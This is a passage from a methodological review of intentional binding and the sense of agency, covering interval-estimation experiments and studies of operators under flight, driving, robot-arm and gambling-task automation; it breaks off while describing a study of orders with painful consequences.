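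To weaken the pull, Wiesing and Zimmermann presented the delays in blocks, reasoning that someone who experiences a block of only 800-millisecond delays is less uncertain about them. Participants saw a pair of virtual gloves and pressed a large red buzzer, watched a replayed hand press it, or saw it go down by itself. The controller in their hand vibrated at every press. They typed their estimates on a virtual keypad. Two further experiments randomized the order of delays again, and the last one also replayed each participant's own recorded movements, as the original study had. Each experiment had 26 participants.

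| Experiment | Own press | Replayed hand | No hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays in blocks, same recordings for everyone | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms |
| Delays in random order, same recordings for everyone | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms |
| Delays in random order, each person's own recordings | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms |

Estimates were shortest for the participant's own press in every experiment. The Bayes factors for a difference between the own press and the replayed hand were 3,194, 9.5 and 4.1, where anything above 3 counts as substantial evidence. The replayed hand never produced reliably shorter estimates than the button that moved alone, and in the first experiment it produced longer ones.

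The results did not support the explanation that had motivated the work. Wiesing and Zimmermann measured central tendency by how steeply each person's estimates rose with the real delays, where a slope of 1 would mean no pull towards the average. The mean slope was 0.49 when the delays were blocked and 0.57 when they were mixed, so blocking had not reduced the pull. Participants may have carried an average over from one block to the next. Wiesing and Zimmermann then tentatively suggested that the hand-tracking cameras in the original study had recorded movements imprecisely. It is still unclear why the two laboratories disagree.

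Wiesing and Zimmermann's design does not quite support their conclusion that binding depends on intention and not on causation. Participants who pressed the buzzer not only intended to press it but also moved an arm and felt it move, while those who watched the replay did neither. The blog post on the original study acknowledges the same limitation. The three experiments give good evidence that pressing a button shortens the perceived interval more than watching a hand press it. Testing whether intention is responsible requires a comparison condition that keeps the movement but removes the intention.

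### Keeping the press in both conditions

Gutzeit and colleagues had participants press a key in both conditions but changed what they believed the press did. The screen showed four icons. Two changed colour at random every 500 to 1,100 milliseconds, and the other two stayed white. In the agency condition, participants pressed the arrow key for a white icon, which turned yellow 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later. In the comparison condition, they pressed the key for one of the flickering icons, and the flickering pair changed colour one last time after the same delay. This last change looked like the earlier ones, as if it would have happened anyway. Participants then held down the space bar to reproduce the interval between the key press and the colour change.

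The 40 participants felt much more responsible in the agency condition, with an average rating of 79% against 26% in the comparison condition. Their reproductions of the interval hardly differed, and were 131 milliseconds too short in the agency condition and 143 milliseconds too short in the comparison condition. The data were about seven times as likely if there was no difference as if binding had the size that earlier estimation studies suggest.

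A preliminary experiment with 40 other people showed that the icons and the reproduction task could detect ordinary binding. In the comparison condition, participants only watched an icon appear and turn yellow. Their reproductions were 149 milliseconds too short after a key press and 79 milliseconds too short after watching, which gives 70 milliseconds of binding. This difference disappeared when people pressed a key in both conditions.

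Gutzeit and colleagues note that the press in their comparison condition did trigger the last colour change. A defender of binding could argue that this connection gave people an unreflective feeling of agency that their ratings did not show. Gutzeit and colleagues reply that participants could hardly have noticed the connection, given the random delays and the flickering beforehand. They also looked separately at the ten participants with the lowest ratings in the comparison condition, who averaged 5% there and 90% in the agency condition, and again found no difference in binding. With only ten people, though, the evidence favoured no difference by just 2 to 1. But if binding reflects a feeling that people cannot report and that their ratings contradict, it is hard to say what observation would confirm that it measures agency.

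Kong and colleagues tested 43 people with three kinds of first event, each followed by a tone after 150, 450 or 750 milliseconds. The participant pressed a key, an experimenter wearing a glove pushed the participant's finger down onto the key, or the computer played a tone. In all three conditions, a cross disappeared from the screen shortly beforehand so that participants could anticipate the first event. A second experiment with 43 other people replaced the final tone with a virtual light bulb switching on, and the first tone with the appearance of the unlit bulb.

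| Outcome | Own press | Passive press | No movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 287 ms | 303 ms | 336 ms |
| Light bulb | 245 ms | 238 ms | 274 ms |

The intervals seemed shorter after either kind of press than after an event without movement, although the evidence for the passive press with a tone fell just short of the usual threshold. Active and passive presses hardly differed. With the bulb, the Bayes factor was 0.15, which is substantial evidence against a difference. With the tone it was 0.82, which is inconclusive. A programming error had changed the timing of the no-movement condition for 12 participants in the tone experiment, and after Kong and colleagues excluded them, the evidence there also favoured no difference.

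These Bayes factors depend on how large an effect one expects. Kong and colleagues based their expectation on the largest binding in an earlier study, 122.5 milliseconds. They found that their conclusion about the bulb holds for expected effects on a scale of 57 milliseconds or more. Wiesing and Zimmermann found differences of only 31 to 37 milliseconds between participants' own presses and a button that moved by itself, so Kong and colleagues could have missed a small effect of intention. Still, if intention adds so little, it can't account for most of what earlier studies called intentional binding.

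### Four explanations and what each predicts

According to the intention account, the intention to produce an effect, or the motor command that carries it out, makes the act and the effect seem closer together in time. According to the causal account, any cause and its effect seem closer together if people believe that one caused the other.

Another explanation is that binding arises because the brain times events imprecisely. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (Kirsch and Kunde, 2022) applies to binding the rules by which people combine sight and touch. If a hand-held object looks 45 millimetres wide but feels 50, and both senses are equally reliable, people perceive 47.5. If sight is four times as reliable, they perceive 46. When the two signals seem only partly connected, the estimates shift towards each other but stay separate, and the less reliable one shifts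 more. For a key press and a tone, this means that the perceived time of the less precisely timed event should shift more. In the 2002 experiment, the perceived time of the press shifted by 15 milliseconds and that of the tone by 46, which would fit if people timed the press about three times as reliably as the tone.

Gutzeit and colleagues prefer a grouping account, according to which people pull together any events that seem to belong to the same episode, such as one trial of an experiment. The accounts lead to different expectations for the two stricter comparisons:

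| Account | Someone else presses the participant's finger down, at a predictable moment | The participant presses, but thinks the effect would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Less binding than with a voluntary press | Less binding than with a press that seems to work |
| Causation | Equal binding, if the press still seems to cause the effect | Little or no binding |
| Combined time signals | Equal binding, if people time the press equally well | Equal binding, if the events still seem connected |
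| Grouping | Equal binding | Equal binding |

Kong and colleagues' results for passive presses are evidence against intention as the explanation for binding, and Gutzeit and colleagues' results for the flickering icons are evidence against both intention and causation. Grouping fits both results. But grouping alone does not explain why the replayed hand produced less binding than a real press in Wiesing and Zimmermann's experiments, since the button and the tone belonged to one trial in every condition. It also does not explain why the perceived times of a vibration and its tone moved apart.

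The idea that the brain combines time signals fits the whole set of results best. A press gives the brain several precise signals about its timing, from the muscles, the skin and the sound of the key, and a replayed hand gives fewer. But like cue integration, this idea can fit almost any result unless researchers separately measure how precisely people time each event.

Attention complicates every account of binding. Gutzeit and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schwarz and Weller briefly changed the colour of the clock hand, a change irrelevant to the task. People's judgements of when the press and the tone occurred shifted towards the colour change, and binding reversed when the colour change came before the press or after the tone.

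The evidence that intention affects binding is stronger in clock experiments than in interval estimation. Gutzeit and colleagues cite work by Desantis and colleagues in which participants showed more binding when they believed they had produced the tone, although another person always produced it. They also cite Lush and colleagues, who found stronger binding for voluntary acts than for passive ones or for acts that felt involuntary after hypnotic suggestion. A meta-analysis of 75 published studies found modest action binding, which was larger for more voluntary actions. These findings suggest that intention or belief contributes to clock scores, though less voluntary comparison conditions are often less predictable too.

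### Whether binding and ratings agree

If binding and ratings both measure a sense of agency, people who show more binding should tend to report more agency. Dewey and Knoblich measured both in the same 78 people and found no such correlation. A few later studies have found one, but most have not.

Vogel, Jording and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression*, gave the Sense of Agency Scale and an interval-estimation task to 39 patients with depression and 42 people without a psychiatric diagnosis. The patients scored lower on the scale, averaging 67 against 79, and showed less binding between a key press and a tone. However, binding was not significantly related to the scale score, either in the whole sample (p = 0.41) or within each group. Two measures can therefore both differ between groups without being related across individuals.

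This is weak evidence that binding and agency are unrelated. The questionnaire asks about life in general, while the task concerns one key. Vogel and colleagues also took the binding score only from the trials with a 650-millisecond delay, the longest, where a stronger pull towards the average would look like binding. Each person completed only ten of these trials in each condition, so the scores are noisy, and noise can hide a real relationship. If the binding score had a reliability of 0.3 and the questionnaire 0.75, a true correlation of 0.4 would shrink to about 0.4 × √(0.3 × 0.75), or 0.19. A sample of 81 would fail to detect a correlation of that size more than half the time.

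Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026), in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, avoided the mismatch by collecting both measures on every trial. In virtual reality, participants pressed a button, or an experimenter pressed it with the participant's finger, and a light bulb came on after 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds. Participants estimated the delay by choosing from five options and rated from 1 to 5 how far they had caused the light to come on. In one experiment with 35 people, the virtual hands stayed still. In another with 35 different people, the virtual hands moved with the participant's own, and participants first practised in front of a virtual mirror.

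Ratings were much higher for active presses in both experiments, but binding did not show the same pattern. When the virtual hands were still, there was no binding at 200 milliseconds, and at the longer delays the passive presses produced the shorter estimates. When the hands moved, binding appeared at 200 milliseconds, vanished at 400 and reversed at 600. Mariano and colleagues suggest that the experimenter's touch and presence gave participants a kind of second-hand agency over the passive presses, but they have not yet tested this directly.

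Only one of the twelve correlations between ratings and time estimates in the two experiments was reliable. Among people whose virtual hands moved, those who gave higher ratings to their active presses also underestimated the 200-millisecond interval more (a correlation of −0.48, where more negative time scores mean greater underestimation). This correlation used each person's raw underestimation in the active trials rather than the difference between active and passive trials, so it does not concern binding in the strict sense. The experiments also differed in the mirror and the method of answering, as well as in whether the virtual hands moved.

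Binding and agency ratings do agree in some studies. In *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences*, they correlated among people with few symptoms of depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves, but not among those with many. In *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency*, both measures fell when experimenters induced a similar detachment.

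The delays at which binding appears also vary between studies. The depersonalisation study found binding only at delays of 500 milliseconds or longer. *Common Intentional Binding Effects across Diverse Sensory Modalities in Touch-free Voluntary Actions* tested 250, 550 and 850 milliseconds and found it only at 250. Vogel and colleagues found that binding before a tone grew with the delay, while Wiesing and Zimmermann found about the same amount at every delay. Differences in how people estimate time are a more likely explanation than differences in agency. If binding measured agency directly, people would have to feel agency over a tone half a second after a key press in some laboratories but not in others.

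### What a careful experimenter should do

The comparison condition should contain the same press as the condition of interest, at a moment the participant chooses, followed by the same kind of event after the same delays. Only the factor under study should differ, such as whether the press decides the outcome or who chose the response. Experimenters can often arrange this with operators, because in many automated systems the operator already presses the same button whether the decision was theirs or the machine's. A condition in which the operator only watches is still useful, but any binding relative to it might come from the movement.

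Including both a passive press and an event without movement, as Kong and colleagues did, shows where the shortening comes from. If the active and passive presses both differ from the event without movement but not from each other, the score reflects movement or its timing. A cue should announce the first event in every condition, and the experimenter should record when that event occurs on every trial. Kong and colleagues lost some of these timings to a recording error and had to infer that the conditions matched.

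Central tendency, the pull of estimates toward the middle of the range, can distort a comparison even when the delays match across conditions. The experimenter should therefore also compare the slopes of estimated against actual delay in the two conditions. If the slopes differ, a difference at the longest delay is weak evidence of binding. Averaging over all the delays mostly cancels the distortion, because the pull lengthens estimates of short intervals about as much as it shortens estimates of long ones. Whether to mix the delays or present them in blocks then matters less, and the one direct test of blocking found no benefit.

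The design should also include ratings of agency, because without them the experimenter cannot tell whether the manipulation changed the sense of agency. If ratings change but binding does not, as happened with the flickering icons, the experimenter should report both results and not treat the unchanged binding as evidence that agency stayed the same.

Most of the experiments in this dispute also have too few participants to reliably detect the effects they look for. Gutzeit and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Tanaka and colleagues that puts binding in interval estimation at about 0.3 standard deviations. If the differences within each person are of that size, detecting them with 80% power takes about 90 participants, and an experiment with 40 has roughly an even chance of finding them. A laboratory that can test only a dozen pilots is unlikely to be able to use binding to tell two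 automated systems apart. It would do better to use the time to collect ratings and to measure directly how much each pilot's actions change the outcome.

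## Testing operators at different levels of automation

Berberian and colleagues tested only thirteen people in their flight simulator but reported a very clear effect of automation on binding. As far as they knew, nobody had measured the sense of agency in an applied setting before, and later studies of automation usually start from their result.

### The simulator experiment

Each participant completed four blocks of nine trials, one for each level of automation, in random order. In every trial, a red circle marked another aircraft on the flight path. The participant or the machine chose a new heading, set it and engaged it, and a green light and a short sound marked the engagement. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict.

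Participants then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds, how long the message had taken to appear after they pressed the "engage" button. When the machine engaged the command itself, they estimated the delay from the green light instead. The experimenters told them that the delay could be anything from 1 to 2,999 milliseconds, but only the three values occurred, each three times per block. Participants answered the question about causing the manoeuvre once, after the ninth trial.

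The time estimates rose and the ratings fell with each step from full operator control to full automation. Both effects were large, with a partial eta squared (the share of variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside) of 0.69 for the time estimates and 0.79 for the ratings. Longer estimates mean less binding, so both measures suggested a gradual loss of agency.

The best evidence comes from the three levels at which the participant had to press the same button before anything happened. The estimates still rose when the machine chose the heading, and rose again when it also set it. Neither the movement nor the manoeuvre's dependence on the press can explain these differences, because both were the same at all three levels. Berberian and colleagues concluded that choosing and planning an action contribute to the sense of agency over its result. Pagliari and colleagues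 describe a similar effect in a simpler task, where people felt more agency when they had more actions to choose from.

### Other explanations for the result

The comparison with full automation is much weaker because the machine took over the last step and the participant stopped moving at the same time. The experiments with passive presses showed that an interval that starts with a press can seem shorter than one that starts with a light, regardless of how much the person feels they caused the outcome.

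Mental effort might explain the rest. An operator who has just picked a heading and dialled it in may still be thinking about it while waiting for the message, and people who attend less to time tend to judge intervals as shorter. Estimates would then be shortest under full operator control even if agency had no effect on time perception.

The results at different delays fit this explanation. Automation clearly changed the estimates at 1,500 and 2,250 milliseconds but not at 750. If a busy participant missed 10% of the pulses from an internal clock, the estimate would be 225 milliseconds too short at the longest delay but only 75 milliseconds too short at the shortest, which would be hard to detect in thirteen people with three trials each. Berberian and colleagues suggest instead that binding occurs in a window that depends on the task. They compare this to how rats learn to avoid a food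 that makes them ill, which they do most easily when the illness comes after a delay that fits normal digestion.

The participants also had no particular skill in flying, so the experiment can't show how experienced pilots would respond. They might regard engaging a heading that the autopilot proposes as an ordinary part of command and feel little loss of agency. Or they might be more sensitive to losing the choice of heading because they have made it many times.

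Each participant gave only one judgement-of-agency rating at each of the four levels. Much of the decline could have come from participants' habit of giving different answers to visibly different conditions.

Berberian and colleagues then correlated the time estimates with the ratings across the four levels, separately for each participant. The average correlation was −0.84, which they took as support for using binding as an implicit measure of agency. Two invented participants show what such a correlation can and can't establish:

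| Steps left to the participant | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A, time estimate | 1.1 s | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 1.4 s |
| Participant A, rating | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Participant B, time estimate | 1.1 s | 1.4 s | 1.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Participant B, rating | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The correlation is −1 for A and −0.89 for B, yet automation changed B's time estimates three times as much as A's and B's ratings only a third as much as A's. If the two measures reflected the same experience, the participant with the larger change in one should have the larger change in the other. Any two quantities that rise or fall steadily with automation will correlate strongly over four points. The correlation of −0.84 therefore shows that both measures responded to the experimenters' manipulation, but not whether they agree about individuals.

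### Time judgements when a computer helps

A computer can also help with the movement itself. In *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012), participants moved a mouse pointer from the centre of a screen to a target on the left or right, as they chose. An algorithm pulled the pointer towards the nearest target with a strength of 0, 3, 6 or 9. At the highest setting, the pointer travelled to the target once the user had left the starting area, even if the hand stopped. Clicking the target caused a beep 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds later, and participants estimated the delay. The 24 people in the analysis each did 36 trials per setting.

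| Assistance | Average error in the estimated delay |
|---|---|
| None | −17 ms |
| Mild | −16 ms |
| Medium | +10 ms |
| High | +5 ms |

Coyle and colleagues found a statistically reliable change in users' sense of agency only between mild and medium help (p < 0.01, about 0.6 standard deviations). They had expected a gradual decline, and suggested that there may instead be a "tipping point" up to which a computer can help without reducing the user's sense of agency.

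The data support a loss of binding somewhere between no help and medium help, but not a sharp threshold. The test statistics imply a standard error of about 13 milliseconds for the comparison between no help and mild help. The results are therefore compatible with a true difference of up to about 26 milliseconds, which is the same size as the drop from mild to medium help. The overall test across the four settings only just reached significance (p = 0.05). Coyle and colleagues did not collect agency ratings, although participants' comments suggested that they noticed even mild help.

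In another experiment by Coyle and colleagues, the choice of input device alone more than doubled binding, so comparisons between consoles need care. Eighteen people caused a beep by pressing a button or by tapping their own forearm, where a small microphone picked up the tap. The beep followed 250 milliseconds after either action. Total binding, measured with the clock method, was 43 milliseconds for the button and 109 for the arm, and 15 of the 18 showed more binding with the arm. In the flight simulator, participants turned a scroll wheel at some levels of automation and not at others, and real equipment often differs even more. Bergström et al. (2022) cite a further study in which tapping the skin gave a stronger sense of agency than tapping a button, but they consider it unclear whether binding and ratings concern control in the same sense.

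### Automation and workload

If mental effort could explain the simulator result, experimenters should vary it separately from automation. Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, did so online with 180 people. A tone followed a key press after 1,250 to 2,250 milliseconds, and participants reproduced the interval by pressing the space bar twice. One group pressed whenever they chose, another pressed after the computer alerted them, and for a third group the computer triggered the tone. Everyone also kept either two or eight letters in memory during the task.

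People who chose when to press reproduced intervals 29 milliseconds too short on average. Those who pressed after an alert made them 31 milliseconds too long, and those who did not press made them 84 milliseconds too long. Individual answers had standard deviations of 367 to 413 milliseconds, so the largest difference between groups is about 0.3 standard deviations. The first two groups both pressed a key, so movement can't explain the 60-millisecond difference between them.

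People recognised letters correctly 95% of the time when they had two to remember and 77% when they had eight. The extra letters affected the reproduced intervals only in the group that received alerts, where the error rose from 2 to 61 milliseconds. Zanatto and colleagues interpret this as a loss of agency when the memory task and the key press compete for the same mental resources. It is unclear from their explanation why people who chose when to press the key were unaffected, since they also had to press it.

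The result is weak evidence against mental effort as the explanation for the simulator experiment. The extra load made intervals seem longer, if anything, while distraction should make them seem shorter. However, participants were still holding the letters in memory while they reproduced the interval. If they also missed pulses of the internal clock during reproduction, they would have waited longer before the second press, which could cancel or reverse this shortening.

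In the alerted group, errors also fell as the delay grew, and with only two letters to remember they became negative beyond 1,750 milliseconds. Zanatto and colleagues suggest that people attribute a tone to the computer's alert when the tone comes soon afterwards, and they recommend that systems alert users about two seconds before they have to act. The experiment does not support that recommendation, because it varied the time between the press and the tone, not the time between the alert and the press. Central tendency would also lead people to overestimate short delays and underestimate long ones, but it should have appeared in the other two groups too, and they showed no effect of delay.

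Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Human-machine sense of agency*, ran the same three arrangements with delays of 500 to 1,500 milliseconds. Binding was again greatest with the least automation, but it was also greater when the memory task was easy. The effect of automation held at both ranges of delay, but the effect of workload changed with the delays and is much less dependable.

### Driving

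Wen and colleagues warn in their review that drivers who feel little agency over a partly automated car may rely on it too much, treating a car that needs constant supervision (level 2) as if it could drive by itself and ask for help when necessary (level 3). Asking drivers to estimate time intervals would interrupt the driving, and the simulator studies here collected only ratings.

Yun, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Relationship between Assisted Driver's SoA and EEG*, had ten people keep a simulated car in its lane at a fixed 60 kilometres an hour. They steered alone, with a program that corrected them when they drifted, or with a program that did all the steering and ignored the wheel. The drivers did not know which condition they were in, though the experimenters had told them that steering might sometimes not work well. On average, they rated their agency over the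 steering lower in both assisted conditions. But five of the ten rated it about as high under full automation as when they steered alone. Yun and colleagues think these drivers probably did not notice that the program had taken over, because it was also keeping the car in its lane.

The experimenters also recorded brain activity and expected the rhythm at 8 to 13 cycles per second to be stronger when agency was low. In the eight people with usable recordings, its strength did not differ reliably between conditions. Six individuals showed differences, but not all in the same direction.

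*Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (Wen, Yun and colleagues, 2021) tested automatic braking that matched what the driver was already trying to do. Nineteen male drivers drove at about 60 kilometres an hour until another car cut in ahead and abruptly slowed. In half of the 40 trials, the system started to brake after 100 milliseconds, without alerting the driver. People in pilot tests had taken about 700 milliseconds to reach the brake pedal.

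Ratings of control over the car's speed were above 5 out of 7 with and without assistance, and assistance had almost no effect on them (partial eta squared 0.001). Drivers thought they drove better with assistance (0.25), and they kept a steadier speed afterwards (0.50), but not a reliably steadier distance.

This result shows that automation does not always lower ratings, at least when it is brief and unannounced. The system braked for at most 4 seconds in trials of 20 to 27 seconds, so drivers may have based their ratings mostly on the time when they were driving without its help. The car would also have slowed even if they had never touched the pedal. An unchanged rating therefore gives little information about how far the driver was responsible for avoiding the collision.

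### A robot arm under shared control

In shared control, the machine's share of the work can be set to any value. The usual method mixes the two commands with a weight, α, between 0 and 1:

output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

α is the robot's share of control, from 0 (the user alone) to 1 (the robot alone). Suppose the user pushes the joystick to the right while the robot's path to the target leads straight ahead. With α = 0.25, the arm moves three parts right and one part ahead, about 18 degrees from the user's direction. The deviation is 45 degrees with α = 0.5 and about 72 degrees with α = 0.75.

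The weight α affects the output only when the user and the robot command different movements. For a given robot command, a change in the user's command changes the output by only (1 − α) times as much, so (1 − α) is a simple measure of the user's actual control over the movement at each moment.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) used this formula to set the direction of a robot arm that people steered towards a small can with a joystick. The joystick still set the arm's speed, except close to the target, and the arm stopped when the user stopped. The 24 participants did one rated trial at each of five weights (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). After each trial, they answered four questions on a five-point scale, for example whether the arm had moved "as if it was obeying my will".

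Agency ratings fell as the weight rose, with the clearest differences in the middle of the range. Most people could tell two weights apart when they differed by 0.2 or more. The robot also took shorter paths at higher weights, and people tended to feel more in control on longer, less efficient paths, with a correlation of 0.52 between agency rating and path length across all 120 trials. Collier and colleagues read this as a trade-off between agency and performance. As with the simulator experiment, a good part of the correlation must come from the manipulation itself, since a higher weight both shortened the path and lowered the rating. The correlation does not show that users who feel less agency get better results.

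Collier and colleagues suggest estimating the feeling of agency from the angle between the movement the user asks for and the movement the arm makes, which a computer can calculate continuously without interrupting the user. Trials with large angles did tend to have low ratings, but the experiment had no implicit measure, so it offers no direct evidence about the feeling of agency. The angle also grows with the weight whenever the two commands differ. It is better understood as a measure of how far the machine overrides its user, which is close to actual control.

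When participants could set the weight with a dial, they did not consistently prefer sole control. The average weight was at or near 0.5 in 54% of trials, near 1 in 20% and 0 in 5%. The dial started at 0.5, and participants did not touch it during the task in two-thirds of the trials, so they may have stayed near the middle mostly out of inertia.

People's sense of agency over a robot may depend more on who instructed it than on how much it does by itself. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and rate their sense of agency over each on a five-point scale. In the statistical model, a robot that acted autonomously after the user taught it scored 0.87 points below one that the user drove by remote control. A fully autonomous robot with the manufacturer's program scored 1.88 points below the user-driven robot,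 and one that a hired operator drove remotely scored 2.00 below it. The two autonomous robots thus differed by about one point. Participants had only seen the robots described, and their ratings may change with use.

### The balloon task

A lower sense of agency might also change what people do. Chen and Zhang (2025) investigated this in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* with a gambling task. Each pump of an on-screen balloon earned the player a small sum, but if the balloon burst, the player lost what it had earned. The study measured risk-taking by the number of pumps on balloons that did not burst.

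In the first experiment, 55 people either pressed a key for every pump or pressed once and let the computer keep pumping, and they could stop at any time. They stopped after an average of 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 by computer, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations.

In the second experiment, with 43 people, the computer always did the pumping, and the levels of automation differed only in how the inflation began. At the highest level, the inflation started by itself. At the second-highest, participants pressed a prescribed key within two seconds of a prompt. At the third, they chose the moment but not the key, and without automation they chose both. Participants saw a text stating the level before each balloon. Their average ratings of control over the inflation rose from 3.8 to 4.1, 4.6 and 5.1 out of 7 as the automation decreased (partial eta squared 0.39). The effect on the number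 of pumps was smaller (0.13). Pumps averaged 20.5, 21.2 and 21.7 at the three automated levels, and the level without automation did not differ reliably from the others.

Chen and Zhang then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. The agency ratings accounted for the whole detectable effect of automation on pumps. However, there are two reasons to doubt that a weaker sense of agency caused the caution. Participants rated their agency after each balloon, so a long and profitable inflation may have raised the rating. The computer also pumped every 0.1 seconds, so the gap between 20.5 and 21.7 pumps corresponds to pressing the stop key about 0.12 seconds earlier. Differences in readiness or attention could easily produce that.

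Participants could also stop the inflation equally well at every level, and stopping was the only decision that affected their earnings. Their control over the money therefore stayed the same, but their ratings fell by more than a point. The ratings varied with participants' freedom to choose how to begin, much as the time estimates in the flight simulator varied with the steps before the final press.

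The third experiment varied how often a warning appeared when a balloon was about half full. Among 51 people, ratings rose from 3.5 to 3.7 to 3.9 and pumps from 32 to 35 to 37 as the share of balloons with warnings increased from 20% to 50% to 80%. The ratings accounted for only about a fifth of the effect on pumps. An attentive player could also tell from the warning roughly how much further the balloon could go, so the extra pumps may have reflected good use of information rather than a taste for risk.

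Chen and Zhang contrast their result with an experiment by Vantrepotte and colleagues in which operators felt more agency when the system was less reliable. The system in Vantrepotte's experiment gave false alarms, while Chen and Zhang's missed dangers. Chen and Zhang suggest that people work harder to check a system that gives false alarms, and come to rely on one that rarely misses anything.

### Where the studies disagree

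The experiments tested different machines, and most of them used only one kind of measure:

| Experiment | People | What the machine took over | Measure | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues | 13 | Choosing, setting and engaging a heading | Binding and ratings | Less agency at every step on both |
| Coyle and colleagues | 24 | Part of a mouse movement | Binding | Less binding between mild and medium help |
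| Zanatto and colleagues, longer delays | 180 | Prompting a key press, then the press itself | Binding | Less binding at every step |
| Yun and colleagues | 10 | Steering | Ratings | Lower on average, but not for half of the drivers |
| Wen and colleagues, braking | 19 | Emergency braking | Ratings | No change |
| Collier and colleagues | 24 | Direction of a robot arm | Ratings | Lower as the robot's weight rose |
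| Chen and Zhang, second experiment | 43 | Starting the inflation | Ratings | Lower at every step |
| *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* | 30 and 30 | Correcting a joystick cursor | Ratings | Higher at 33% automation, lower than without it only beyond 90% |

The binding experiments all found less binding with more automation. None of them increased the machine's share of the work while keeping everything else about the person's task the same, so they are better evidence that automation changes time judgements than that it reduces the sense of agency.

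The ratings are less consistent across studies, and this seems to be partly because of what participants knew. Ratings fell steadily when participants did visibly different things at each level, as in the simulator, or read on the screen how much the machine would do, as in the balloon task. In the robot-arm study, the experimenters had explained the weight to participants and asked them to compare levels of assistance. Participants in the car and cursor experiments were given no such information, and their ratings stayed level, differed between participants, or rose. Someone who knows that the machine is doing more can infer that they are doing less, without feeling any different.

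Knowing about the computer's help is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* also cites an experiment in which help raised felt control even after the experimenters had told people about it. The cursor and the car helped people with a continuous action they were already doing, toward the same goal, while the simulator and the balloon task took decisions away from them. Choosing when to act may matter less than choosing what to do or whether to do it, but the evidence conflicts. Chen and Zhang cite a 2023 study by Zanatto and colleagues in which restricting either of the latter two choices reduced agency, while restricting timing made no significant difference. In Chen and Zhang's own experiment, ratings fell from 4.6 to 4.1 when the computer also dictated when to act. But in that condition the computer would start by itself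 if nobody pressed, so participants also lost the decision whether to start.

### Telling the operator what the machine will do next

Since knowledge affects ratings, a designer might raise felt control by changing the information operators receive. *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two experiments with an aircraft supervision task, using messages that told operators what the system was about to do. The idea comes from research on how prior thoughts affect agency, such as the experiment in which people reported some control over another person's hands after hearing the movements announced in advance. The messages improved performance and made the system more acceptable to operators, and Le Goff and colleagues concluded that this approach can help supervisors keep a strong sense of control.

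Other experiments had similar results. *Sense of Agency in Human – AI Interaction* (Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that people's implicit sense of agency in a simulated self-driving car was highest when the car explained both its immediate and its longer-term intentions. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* reports that people had a stronger sense of agency, were more confident and performed better when a system gave information about its decisions, and also when it relieved them of some of the mental effort of deciding. The effect of reducing mental effort was the opposite of that in the flight simulator.

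A message announcing the system's next action changes the operator's feeling of control while the machine's share of the work stays the same. Whether actual control also changes depends on what the operator can do with the message. An operator who learns that the aircraft is about to turn left, and has time to cancel the turn, can prevent a mistake. An operator who can't cancel the turn can predict it better but has no more control over it. An experimenter could distinguish the feeling of control from actual control by having the system occasionally announce a wrong manoeuvre and counting how often operators stop it.

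In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), participants pressed a key to stop a moving circle near a goal, knowing that on 86% of trials the circle would stop on its own. On half of those automatic trials, the circle briefly flashed white when they pressed. Participants reported more control over stopping the circle when it flashed, although the key changed only its colour. An experimenter who compared two consoles by ratings alone would therefore prefer the one with the flash, even if the operator could not stop the circle with either.

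## Testing operators who instruct a machine or authorise its action

In most of the experiments on automation, people still did part of the task, even if they only pressed the button that started a manoeuvre. Many operators now only give an order or approve a proposal, and another person or a machine carries it out. Psychologists studied this arrangement between people before they studied it with computers.

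### Giving orders to people

Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, had 28 volunteers work in pairs as leader and follower. The leader chose when to press a key, and the press sounded a tone 100 to 600 milliseconds later. The tone signalled the follower to press a key as fast as possible. On each trial, one of the two estimated either the interval from the leader's press to the tone or the interval from the tone to the follower's press. In a second experiment with 24 other people, the follower's press sounded another tone, and the pairs also estimated the interval from that press to that tone.

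Leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for the first two intervals, by 0.33 to 0.55 standard deviations. For the third interval, from the follower's press to its tone, the difference was 0.10 and not reliable. Pfister and colleagues concluded that leaders felt agency over the follower's response. They were less sure why this feeling did not extend to the tone that response produced, but suggested that the tone came too long after the leader's press or that too many events came in between.

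Both results are hard to interpret because the only comparison was between leader and follower. During the second interval, the follower was hurrying to respond while the leader listened. In the first experiment, people underestimated every interval except their own reaction time as followers, so the apparent binding in leaders may come from the odd way people judge their own reaction times. During the third interval, the follower had just pressed the key that caused the tone, which normally produces binding. Equal estimates could therefore mean that neither person showed binding or that both did.

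In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested orders with painful consequences. Thirty-six women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys, only one of which gave the victim an electric shock. Either key produced a tone after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds. Each shock earned the agent five cents. In one condition, the agent chose the key while the commander watched. In the other, the commander told the agent which key to press, and both earned the money.

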